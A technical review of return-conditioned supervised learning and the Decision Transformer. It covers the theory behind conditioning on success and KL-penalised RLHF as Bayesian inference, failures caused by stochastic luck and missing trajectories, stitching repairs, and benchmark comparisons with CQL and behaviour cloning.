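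In practice, people more often define success as a return above a threshold. Russo shows that the gain in true performance, relative to the gain from faithful labels, is the product of two numbers. One is the square root of the ratio of the action-influences, which is large if the threshold separates actions sharply. The other is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the threshold and under the true return. If this correlation is negative, conditioning lowers true performance.

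Russo illustrates both effects with a hundred options. One has returns close to its mean of 0.9, and the other 99 have a mean of 0.5, with returns clustered near 0 and 1. Faithful labels favour the good option over any other by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the good option succeeds 99% of the time and a typical other option 37%, so the factor rises to 2.7. But at a threshold of 0.99, the good option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical other option 6.4%, so conditioning favours the worse options. The Decision Transformer conditions on an exact return, which is also a substitute for the true objective and carries the same risk. In longer episodes, chance events can distort its choices further.

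Training one model for several goals at once also loses the guarantee. Suppose action x reaches goal 1 in 60% of trials and goal 2 in 40%, and action y does the reverse. An agent that already picks the better action for each goal succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose we pool its data, label every trial with the goal it reached, and train a new model. Half of the pooled actions are x, and 60% of the trials that reached goal 1 began with x, so the new model picks x for goal 1 only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 52%, a relative loss of about 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues report a loss of about the same proportion in a similar example with a continuous range of actions. More data or a larger network would not help, because pooling discards the agent's knowledge of which action suits which goal. They also proved that in some environments, repeating the procedure makes the policy worse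 every time.

### Exponential weights and the KL penalty

In a one-step problem, k rounds of conditioning multiply the behaviour policy's probability of each action by Qᵏ = exp(k · ln Q). Many reinforcement learning methods use weights of this exponential form, with some other reward in place of ln Q. These weights solve the optimisation problem behind RLHF.

Let x be an action, a trajectory or a complete piece of text, let r(x) be its reward, and let π₀ be the original policy or language model. The aim is to maximise

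J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from π₀. Now define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all x, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in J(π), the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

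J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses this identity.

In the one-step example, let the reward of an action be its success chance, 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, and let β be 0.2. The weights are e¹ = 2.72 for a and e⁴ = 54.6 for b, so the best policy picks b 69% of the time and succeeds 61% of the time. Its J after the penalty is 0.41. Always picking b succeeds more often, but its J is only 0.34. The original policy has a J of 0.26.

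| Policy | Probability of b | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 10% | 26% |
| Conditioned on success once | 31% | 38% |
| Conditioned on success twice | 64% | 58% |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 17% | 30% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.2 | 69% | 61% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1 | 98% | 79% |

With exponential weights, an engineer can get as close to the maximum as desired by lowering β, whereas conditioning on success has no such setting. Conditioning also depends on the ratio of the success chances, while exponential weighting depends on their difference. If a succeeded 0.2% of the time and b 0.8%, conditioning would still pick b 31% of the time, because b is still four times as likely to succeed. Exponential weights with β = 0.2 would pick b only about 10% of the time, and the engineer would need a much smaller β to raise that share.

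The methods coincide if the reward is the log of the chance of success and β is 1, since exp(ln Q) = Q. In a one-step problem, the conditioned policy therefore maximises the average log chance of success minus the KL divergence, and it also solves Russo's trust-region problem. A policy can exactly solve more than one optimisation problem, so finding one such problem does not settle what the method is "really" optimising.

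### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied the identity to language models. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and nobody wants a language model that always writes the same thing. With the penalty, the best policy is π*, which Korbak and colleagues read as a Bayesian posterior. The original model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, the probability of some desirable event given the text x. (Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative, but subtracting a constant from all of them leaves π* unchanged.)

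If r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. RLHF is then a form of *variational inference*, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that the network can represent.

On this reading, the target distribution is separate from the method used to reach it, and reinforcement learning is one such method. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own samples, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), has the same target. The essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes how a decision transformer can also reach it, by conditioning on target returns drawn with exponential weighting, the method Kumar, Peng and Levine used. For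 text, where no chance events intervene between the model's choices and the result, RLHF and return-conditioned prediction can therefore have the same ideal end point.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, and that a method other than reinforcement learning achieves results comparable to RLHF by moving the model towards a target distribution. In the later thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak adds that including the penalty in the reward makes the reward depend on the policy being trained, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not allow.

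These points show that the penalty matters, but each description can be derived from the other, and the Bayesian one has yet to predict much that the other does not. Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and offers little guidance on settings such as β. The "evidence" is also unusual, because nobody observes the desirable event. A reward model supplies its probability and an engineer uses β to set its weight, so the posterior gives too much probability to texts that the reward model overrates.

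### Perfect models and real ones

These results all describe ideal policies, which a trained network only approximates. Russo gives one bound on the resulting error. If the network's loss on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of the ideal conditioned policy by at most √(MΔ/2). M measures the mismatch between the states in the successful recordings and those that the ideal policy would visit. It equals 1 when each action has only one possible result, as in text generation. An excess loss of 0.02 then means the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. But Δ adds up over the whole episode, so for a reply of 1,000 tokens with an excess of 0.001 per token, Δ is 1 and the bound is 71 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much use.

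Fan notes that practical RLHF algorithms optimise approximations to J(π) and may not attain π* either. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with simply stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. There is no particular reason to expect a model stopped early to match the posterior, even if both diverge equally from the original model. The identity also cannot establish whether trained language models behave like conditioned predictors at all.

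The most important gap is that none of these theorems constrains what a network does when asked for a return higher than any in the data, such as 12 for the mail robot. The conditioned policy is undefined for such returns, yet requesting them is one of the main ways people have tried to make the method do better than its examples.

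## Theory: why luck and missing trajectories mislead the method

Recorded returns can also mislead the method, even with unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly. A high return may have come from luck, and then copying the actions will not reproduce it. A log can also contain every move of an excellent route even though no single trajectory follows the whole route, and then no return label marks those moves as good.

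### Lucky returns

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always gives a return of 5, and a risky one, which gives 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The log holds a thousand choices, half of each kind, so it contains 500 returns of 5, about 100 of 10 and about 400 of 0. A user who wants the highest return asks the model for 10. Every recorded 10 came from the risky action, so the model always takes that action and gets an average return of 2, whereas a behaviour clone would average 3.5.

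This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success cannot make success less likely. Success here means a return of exactly 10, and conditioning on it doubles its probability from 10% to 20%, but the user wanted a high average return.

Asking for a return of 5 would solve the problem. Asking for "at least 5" would nearly solve it, because the model would play safe five times in six and average 4.5. But the user would have to know that 5 is a dependable return and 10 is a lucky one. In long episodes with many chance events, the highest returns in a log tend to be the luckiest.

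Sometimes adjusting the target doesn't help. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) use a task with three actions, all equally common in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A model asked for 1 takes the safe action two thirds of the time and the risky one a third of the time, for an average of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. With the best target they could find, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, although always taking the safe action would have earned 1. They point out that the usual benchmarks don't reveal this weakness, because simulated walking robots and Atari games are almost deterministic, so an action sequence that worked once will generally work again.

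### Labels that leave luck out

Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and perfect prediction, an agent conditioned on a label reliably achieves the outcome it is asked for if and only if the label carries no information about chance events. More precisely, given the history and the actions, learning the label must not change the probabilities of the next state. A label that only identified the action would meet this condition, but a return of 10 does not, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

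Their method, ESPER, first trains one network to sort the trajectories into groups and a second to predict each next state using the group as an extra input. Training pushes the first network to form groups that help predict actions but not next states. Next, ESPER replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its group. Finally, an ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the new labels. In the gamble between 5 and 10, the groups would be the safe choices, with the label 5, and the risky ones, with the label 2. The highest available target is then 5, which leads to the safe action.

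Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile game where new tiles appear at random. Plain return-conditioning won about 60% of games at best, and training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference. ESPER won between 30% and 80%, depending on the target. In Connect Four, against an opponent that plays one column unreliably, ESPER won nearly every game. The size of the improvement there is unclear because the baseline's best average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.2 in the paper's text but 0.8 in its results table.

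ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, the training of its two competing networks is sensitive to settings, and different runs can group trajectories differently. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) add in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards. They also object that two very different behaviours with the same average return get the same label, so the model blends them.

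Their alternative keeps a richer label z, a vector that summarises what happens later in the episode. It imposes two constraints at every step:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The constraints therefore allow the label to describe the agent's future actions but not its future luck. Yang and colleagues proved that an agent using a given label then gets the same average return as the recorded trajectories with that label. The proof splits the probability of a trajectory into the probabilities of its actions, rewards and state changes. The policy copies the action probabilities, and the constraints make the reward and state-change probabilities the same as in the real environment. The theorem assumes perfectly trained networks and data that reflect the environment's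 true probabilities.

A user cannot ask for a large z, since z is a vector with no obvious order. The program instead samples many candidate labels, uses a value function to estimate the return of each, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The value function trains on observed returns, so there is no bootstrapping. But picking the highest of many estimates tends to select overestimates, as the maximum in Q-learning does. Yang and colleagues tested their method in a grid game with slippery ice, using data in which 70% of the actions were random. It still learnt a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer hardly improved on behaviour cloning.

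### Collecting new data

In the gamble, the agent would not correct its mistake by acting, recording the results and training again. It would collect plenty of zeros, but those only show the model what to do when the requested return is 0. Every return of 10 would still come from the risky action.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies this loop of acting and retraining for agents that pursue goals. Its example uses the same numbers as the earlier pooling example, with two actions that each reach their own goal in 60% of trials and the other goal in the rest. After one round of retraining, the success rate is 52%, and it stays there in all later rounds, even if the agent started with the best possible policy. ("Diverge" in the title means settling away from the best policy; no estimate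 grows without limit.) Luck is again the cause, because two fifths of the attempts end at the wrong goal by accident, and relabelling turns each accident into an example of how to reach that goal.

They also proved, more generally, that retraining cannot converge to the best policy when two goals call for different actions with one step to go and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. This holds however much data each round collects.

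The damage shrinks as the environment becomes more predictable. If each action reaches its own goal with probability p, the agent settles at a success rate of p² + (1 − p)² instead of the achievable p. For p = 0.9 that is 82% instead of 90%, and for p = 0.99 it is 98% instead of 99%. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that this holds generally. In a deterministic environment the loop converges to the best policy, and in one that is close enough to deterministic it comes close to the best after any finite number of rounds. To extend the result to the limit of infinitely many rounds, they had to assume either that the starting situations include every state that matters or that there is only one best policy. Neither assumption is needed if each round mixes in a few random actions, roughly as a version of the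 Decision Transformer for online training does.

These results help to explain why the method works on simulated robots. But in some environments where a few transitions are random and others impossible, a tiny change in the probabilities can sharply change the agent's success rate. The analysis also covers only finite environments with unlimited data, so it doesn't account for the errors of neural networks.

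### When return-conditioning provably works

For a single round of training on a fixed log, the clearest guarantee comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Let f(s) be the target return that the agent uses in state s. Episodes last H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem has three conditions:

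1. *Coverage.* From every starting state s₁, the behaviour policy earns exactly f(s₁) with probability at least α, which is above zero.
2. *Near-determinism.* Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
3. *Consistency.* The target falls by the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′), where s′ is the next state.

A perfectly trained model then satisfies

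average target − average return obtained ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

If the user picks the right target, the agent's return is also within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best possible, so the agent is optimal when ε = 0.

The proof is easiest to follow when nothing is random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent produces a particular sequence of actions is a product with one factor per step:

π₀(aₜ | sₜ) · P(f(sₜ) | sₜ, aₜ) / P(f(sₜ) | sₜ),

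where P is the behaviour policy's chance of earning the target from there on. Without randomness, earning f(sₜ) after action aₜ is the same event as earning f(sₜ₊₁) from the next state. The numerator at each step therefore cancels the denominator at the next. What remains is the behaviour policy's probability for the whole sequence, divided by the chance of the target from the start, and it is zero for any sequence that misses the target. The agent simply replays recorded action sequences that earned exactly what the user asked for. Randomness spoils each cancellation by up to ε, and the division by α magnifies the error.

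The guarantee is weak for long episodes. If H = 100 and 1% of recorded episodes reached the target, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0001, or less than one surprise in 10,000 steps, because the shortfall cannot exceed 100 anyway. Up to constant factors, the dependence on ε and α cannot be improved.

The method needs a nearly deterministic environment, even when unlikely outcomes seem rare. In one of the paper's examples, a good action yields a return of 1 with probability 1 − ε and a bad action does so with probability ε, but the behaviour policy takes the good action only a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.1, the good action produces a return of 1 in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of trials, and the bad one in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of trials, compared with 18% in the data and 90% for always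 taking the good action. Conditioning on 0, the only other recorded return, does worse. Yang and colleagues' method performed close to optimally on this problem.

Coverage can fail badly even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task where the first action selects one of two branches. On the good branch, the agent can earn a point per step, but the behaviour policy takes the necessary action only a tenth of the time. On the bad branch, a point takes two steps, and the behaviour policy takes the necessary action half the time at each, so it earns each point with probability 0.25. A return of five points is then about a hundred times as likely on the bad branch, so a model conditioned on that return chooses the bad branch. In an episode of H steps, only returns above H/2 are impossible on the bad branch, and the chance of recording one is at most 10^(−H/2),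 or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Value learning needs only examples of the individual moves, which are plentiful.

They reproduced the effect with neural networks trained on random walks near a small goal region. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost every walk that reached it had a low return, and the return-conditioned models never learnt to earn a positive return. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the same models did well, though not as well as the best value-based method.

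Learning from a limited number of logged trajectories adds further error. In their bound, this error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The error is larger when the target return is rare.

Value learning also has a demanding condition, called *Bellman completeness*. The network must be able to represent the targets that the Bellman equation computes from any estimates the network can hold. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of tasks where the final Q-values are simple but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. If the estimates start at zero, the first targets are just the rewards, and the network's width must grow in proportion to the number of states to represent them all. A return-conditioned network of fixed size is enough for the same tasks,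 but only if the log already contains an optimal trajectory.

The consistency condition is the easiest to meet, because the usual run-time loop subtracts each reward from the target. Without the subtraction, the target would soon stop matching the log. But the subtraction also ties the agent to the total return set at the start, which becomes a problem when the best trajectory is missing from the log.

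### Routes that nobody travelled

Suppose a log contains many copies of three trips. One goes from A to B and stops there, for a return of 0. Another goes from A to E, for a return of 3. The third goes from C to B and on to the goal, for a return of 10, all of it received at the goal. Each move always has the same result. The best plan from A is to go through B to the goal, but no recorded trip does so.

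Q-learning finds this route in two updates. At B, stopping is worth 0 and going to the goal is worth 10. The value of moving from A to B is then 0 + max(0, 10) = 10, while moving to E is worth 3. The agent therefore goes to B and then to the goal. The 10 came from a trip that started at C, but that doesn't matter because the update uses only the values of the actions available at B.

A return-conditioned model labels the move from A to B with 0, because the return after that move was 0. The agent goes to E if the user asks for 3, but if the user asks for 0, it goes to B, where the target is still 0, and stops. No trip from A earned 10, so the network has to extrapolate if the user asks for 10. The user could ask for 0 at A and then switch to 10 at B, but this breaks the consistency condition and requires already knowing the value of B.

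A longer log helps only if the operators' choice at B did not depend on where they had come from. Some trips from A would then eventually continue to the goal. The random walks in Chen and colleagues' shortest-path puzzle met this condition, but here everyone who reached B from A stopped. Even when the condition holds, a route that requires many lucky choices in a row may be too rare to appear in the log.

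Giving a model the history can make the problem worse. A model given only the current state might respond to a target of 10 at B. A Decision Transformer is also given the start of the trip at A, and no logged trip from A reached the goal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested both kinds of model on a simulated point that had to get around a wall. Some recorded paths went from the start towards the top of the map, and others went from the left side to the goal. The model without history joined the two kinds of path and did almost as well as value learning, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added a third set of paths that led from the start in the wrong direction, the model without history failed too. It had apparently followed the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the target was informative, so its earlier success was not really due to conditioning.

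Zhou and colleagues proved that return-conditioned methods can fail even when the log contains every action in every state. For any such method that sees only the current state, they could construct a deterministic task with a log this complete where the resulting policy falls at least half a point short of the best return. This happens because the labels record sums of rewards, so two tasks with different rewards can produce the same labelled data but require different actions. They proved a similar result for Decision Transformers with any length of history, under an assumption about how such a model generalises to situations it has not seen.

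### Repairs for stitching

To prefer B over E at A, the agent needs information from a trip that never visited A. Any fix must therefore carry information from one trip to another, and existing methods do this in different ways. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) review several before proposing their own.

The Q-learning Decision Transformer trains a Q-function, uses it to relabel the returns in the log, and then trains a Decision Transformer on the relabelled data. If the Q-values are accurate, the move from A to B gets the label 10, which solves the problem. This requires a complete run of value learning, including bootstrapping and the maximum over actions, and any errors in the Q-function pass into the labels. Training the final model is stable because the labels are fixed, but they no longer record the returns that were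 observed.

The Elastic Decision Transformer keeps the labels unchanged and adjusts how much history the model sees at run time, dropping earlier steps when they seem to hold the agent back. This helps at B, where dropping the visit to A lets the model follow the trips that came from C. At A, there is no history to drop, and the best recorded return is still the 3 at E. The method can therefore help the agent make better use of a good state it happens to reach, but it does not steer the agent toward one. It also has to estimate the highest achievable return.

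The method of Zhou and colleagues creates the missing trips. It learns a model of the environment and a clone of the behaviour policy, and uses them to simulate new episodes from recorded starting states. The clone's only input is the current state, so at B it sometimes continues to the goal whether the trip began at A or C. The method keeps the simulated episodes whose predicted return is higher than any in the log, and trains a return-conditioned model on those. This rule would discard the trip from A through B to the goal, because its return of 10 only equals the best in the log. Comparing each trip with others from the same starting state would avoid that.

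In a simulated maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, this method averaged 91.5 and the Decision Transformer 57.2. On a robot task of picking up an object and placing it in a tray, with the two steps recorded separately, it succeeded 48% of the time. The Decision Transformer never succeeded, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the lack of complete demonstrations. This approach does not use bootstrapping, but keeping only the episodes with the highest predicted returns will favour those where the learned model is too optimistic. In a random environment it will also favour lucky episodes, and Zhou and colleagues leave such environments as an open problem.

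### How much value learning comes back

Liu and colleagues wanted provable stitching without value learning. The simpler form of their method drops the consistency condition and, at every step, sets the target to the highest return recorded from the current state. They proved that in a deterministic environment this is never worse than any fixed target within the data. In the example, an agent that reaches B now has a target of 10 and goes to the goal. But at A its target is 3 and it goes to E, so the simpler form doesn't find the best route either.

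Their extended version relabels the log from the last step backwards. The new label for a move is the larger of two sums:

new label = max(r + best label at the next state, r + new label of the next step in the same trip).

One pass raises the label on the A-to-B move from 0 to 0 + 10 = 10. The best label at A is now 10, so the agent takes the right route. They proved that in a deterministic environment with episodes of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions in the log.

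Liu and colleagues describe this as an extension of return-conditioning towards dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. They stress that each pass uses only labels from the previous pass and never needs the optimal values. But Q-learning also works from its current estimates, and the new label is a reward plus a maximum over what is possible next, much like the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In a small deterministic problem this is harmless, because every label is an achievable return. If a network has to estimate the best label, the targets contain estimates, which makes this bootstrapping. There is still a safeguard, because the maximum covers only recorded actions and so excludes ones like the unused goods lift.

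Estimating a maximum from data can also go wrong. Liu and colleagues show that expectile regression can produce targets that nobody achieved, like the 7.9 in the mail robot's lobby, where all the recorded returns were 7 or 8. They prefer *quantile regression*, which estimates a value that a chosen share of the recorded returns do not exceed. With enough data and the right share, it recovers the highest recorded return exactly. The right share depends on how rare good trips are. In their maze, when 10% of the trips reached the goal, a share of 0.95 worked but 0.85 failed. When only 1% reached it, they needed 0.99.

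Their experiments suggest that large problems still need a Q-function. In a medium-sized maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the plain Decision Transformer scored 0 on a scale where an expert scores roughly 100. Adding the one-step target raised the score only to about 3, while a version that also used a previously trained Q-function scored about 50.

The repair for stitching also conflicts with the repairs for luck. In the gamble, the highest recorded return is 10, so an agent that is always conditioned on the highest recorded return always takes the risky action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in random environments. Yang and colleagues' method handles luck but, as they acknowledge, does not stitch.

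Using accurate Q-values as labels would solve both problems. The labels would be 5 and 2 for the two actions in the gamble, and 10 and 3 for the two moves from A. But an agent with accurate Q-values could choose the action with the highest one. The return-conditioned model would then mainly keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, which is useful when the Q-values are unreliable but is a smaller role than replacing value learning.

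### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Another error comes from facts missing from the log. Suppose the mail robot's office has two doors, and each morning the caretaker locks one at random and phones the operators to say which. The operators always steer to the unlocked door. It sticks on one push in five, so they keep pushing until it opens. The log records the movements but not the phone calls.

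The robot has to work without the call. The model gives each door a probability of one half, and the robot happens to go left, where its first push fails. Before the push, the chance that the left door was open but stuck was 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, and the chance that it was locked was 1/2. The probability that it is open is now only 1/6, so the robot should try the other door. But every operator in the log who failed on the first push pushed again, because they knew the door was open. The model therefore predicts another push, and if the door is locked, the robot may keep pushing indefinitely.

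An operator's choice to go left was good evidence that the left door was open. The same action appears in the model's input sequence when the robot goes left at random, although that choice is no evidence about the door. In causal inference, the robot's own action is called an *intervention*. An agent should learn from what it observes after an intervention, but not from its own choice to intervene. Paster and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that Ortega and colleagues gave a general account of such errors in 2021 and called them delusions.

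Raising the target return does not help, because no operator in the log switched doors. The constraints of Yang and colleagues do not help either, because their theorem assumes that an action's outcomes are as likely in the log as they will be for the agent. In the log, the left door was always open when an operator chose it, but for the robot it is open half the time.

Similarly, if a Decision Transformer uses its history to identify the policy it is imitating, as Chen and colleagues suggested, one clumsy action could count as evidence of a clumsy policy and make further clumsy actions more likely.

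More recordings of the same kind would only strengthen the false association between the robot's choice and the open door. Engineers can remove this association by adding the phone calls to the log and giving the robot the same information. They can also let the robot make its own trips and train on them, since the door it chooses on those trips is locked half the time.

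## Benchmark experiments: comparisons with value learning and plain imitation

According to the theory, return-conditioned prediction should work well when little depends on chance and the log contains episodes that are good from start to finish. Many benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning are like this. They use video games and simulated robots, where researchers can run a trained policy as often as they like. The Decision Transformer attracted attention in 2021 because it scored about as well as conservative Q-learning (CQL) on such tasks. Later experiments reversed part of that comparison and cast doubt on how much the transformer contributes.

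### Atari games

Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four Atari games, 1% of the experience a DQN agent had gathered while learning the game. They repeated the training with three random seeds. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Without return tokens | One step of history | Cloning the best 10% |
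|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 73.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer beat CQL on Breakout and Seaquest, came close on Pong and lost badly on Qbert. CQL has the higher average over the four games, 107 against 98, though Breakout dominates both averages. The Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain because its scores over three seeds had a standard deviation of 97.5. That gives a standard error of the mean of about 56, which is as large as the lead. Chen and colleagues took the CQL scores from earlier work and give no spread for them.

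Without its return tokens, the model is a behaviour clone with the same network and history. It scores about half as high on Breakout, a fifth lower on Pong, and about the same on the other two games. Cutting the history to a single step while keeping the return tokens lowers the score more on every game. The history therefore seems to matter more than the return tokens on Atari.

They also tested filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates only the best-scoring episodes. If the Decision Transformer only picks out good episodes and copies them, this simpler method should do equally well. On Atari, filtered cloning did far worse, and on Breakout and Pong it improved steadily as the filter let more data through. The best tenth of such a small dataset is probably too little to learn from. The Decision Transformer can also learn from poor episodes, since much of what a network must learn about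 a game is the same at any score.

Later experiments support the idea that a lack of data limited the Decision Transformer's performance. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023), giving the model five times as much data raised its average Atari score 2.5-fold. Making the network deeper, from 6 layers up to 64, did not help on its own and may have hurt.

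### Walking robots

D4RL, the most widely used collection of logs for offline learning, includes logs from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, which earn rewards for moving forward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Each robot has three standard logs. The "medium" log comes from a partly trained policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. The "medium-replay" log contains all the data recorded while training a policy to that level, and the "medium-expert" log combines medium and expert episodes.

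Over these nine logs, Chen and colleagues reported an average score of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL. Plain behaviour cloning averaged 47.7, calculated here from the individual scores because their table swaps its two averages for cloning. They also tested Reacher, a task outside D4RL where CQL did poorly. Including it lowers the average to 69.2 for the Decision Transformer and 54.2 for CQL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares 74.7 with 54.2, which nearly doubles the gap over the nine logs because only the CQL figure includes Reacher.

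The gap of 10.8 points reversed when CQL was run on corrected data. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an early version of the logs. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) point out in *RvS* that a later version fixed faults in the data and that scores from the two versions are not comparable. They ran CQL on the corrected logs, where it averaged 80.6, about six points above the Decision Transformer. Bhargava and colleagues trained both methods themselves with five seeds and found the same order, with 83.6 for CQL and 77.5 for the Decision Transformer.

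Filtered cloning does much better here than on Atari, because the logs are larger. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on eight logs, including two from Reacher. They reported an average of 56.7 for cloning the best 10% and 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although the Decision Transformer's individual scores in their table average 54.9. They noted that choosing the best percentage requires trials in the environment, so they treated filtered cloning as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical rival. But Emmons and colleagues used a fixed 10% on all nine D4RL walking logs and still averaged 74.0, almost the same as the Decision Transformer.

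### Is the transformer necessary?

Emmons and colleagues also replaced the transformer with an ordinary network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and takes only the current state and the requested return as input. It averaged 71.7 on the nine walking logs, three points below the Decision Transformer.

Srivastava and colleagues found that adding the request as a plain input gave very inconsistent results. Emmons and colleagues attribute such failures to the size and regularisation of the network. A return-conditioned network has to represent mediocre as well as good behaviour, so it needs more capacity than reinforcement learning policies usually have. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation, is also necessary on some tasks but makes the results worse on others.

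What the network conditions on can matter more than its architecture. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and few recorded trips cover the whole route. Conditioning on the goal's position gave an average score of 53.5, against 25.6 for conditioning on the return and 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. The position specifies where the robot should go, which the return does not. The comparison is not quite even, because using the goal requires knowing how the task defines its reward. Value-learning results can also depend heavily on the implementation. CQL's published average on AntMaze is 50.6, but Emmons and colleagues got only 11.4 when they tried to reproduce it with open-source code.

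Both supervised methods scored poorly when trained on logs of random actions in the walking tasks. The two-layer network averaged 3.8 and the Decision Transformer 3.9, while CQL reached 10.1, which is also a poor score. The gap fits the theory, since random logs contain almost no good episodes to imitate.

*How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (2022) proposes that treating reinforcement learning as sequence modelling matters more than the transformer itself, and tests this by replacing the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Emmons and colleagues' results with a two-layer network suggest that the sequence may not matter much either, at least for walking robots. Bhargava and colleagues likewise found no benefit from more than one step of history on D4RL, whereas on Atari a history of 64 steps worked best. A walking robot's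 sensors already report its full state, so earlier steps add little.

An agent needs history when it has to use information it can no longer observe. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) introduces a task where the agent sees a series of up to ten instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. A plain Decision Transformer cannot solve this task when the instructions have left its context window. Decision Titan adds a memory, a small network whose weights change during the episode, and it learnt to recall information across gaps 20 times as long as the window. All the training episodes came from a perfect policy and had the same return, so this experiment tests memory but not return-conditioning.

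### Delayed rewards

Value learning should perform worst when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, because bootstrapping passes information back one step at a time. Chen and colleagues tested this with a grid world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key.

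The logs contained only random behaviour, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 recorded episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of trials and CQL in 13.3%. With 1,000 episodes, of which only about 30 would have been successful, they succeeded in 71.8% and 13.1%. Cloning only the successful episodes worked about as well, succeeding in 95.1% of trials with 10,000 episodes and 69.9% with 1,000. The advantage over CQL therefore comes from judging each action by the final outcome of its episode, which filtering also does without a transformer or a return token.

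For a second test, Chen and colleagues took the Hopper logs and moved all the reward in each episode to the last step. The Decision Transformer lost at most seven points, while CQL collapsed:

| Hopper log | CQL, usual rewards | CQL, delayed rewards | Decision Transformer, delayed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.0 | 5.2 | 60.7 |
| Medium-replay | 48.6 | 2.0 | 78.5 |
| Medium-expert | 111.0 | 9.0 | 107.3 |

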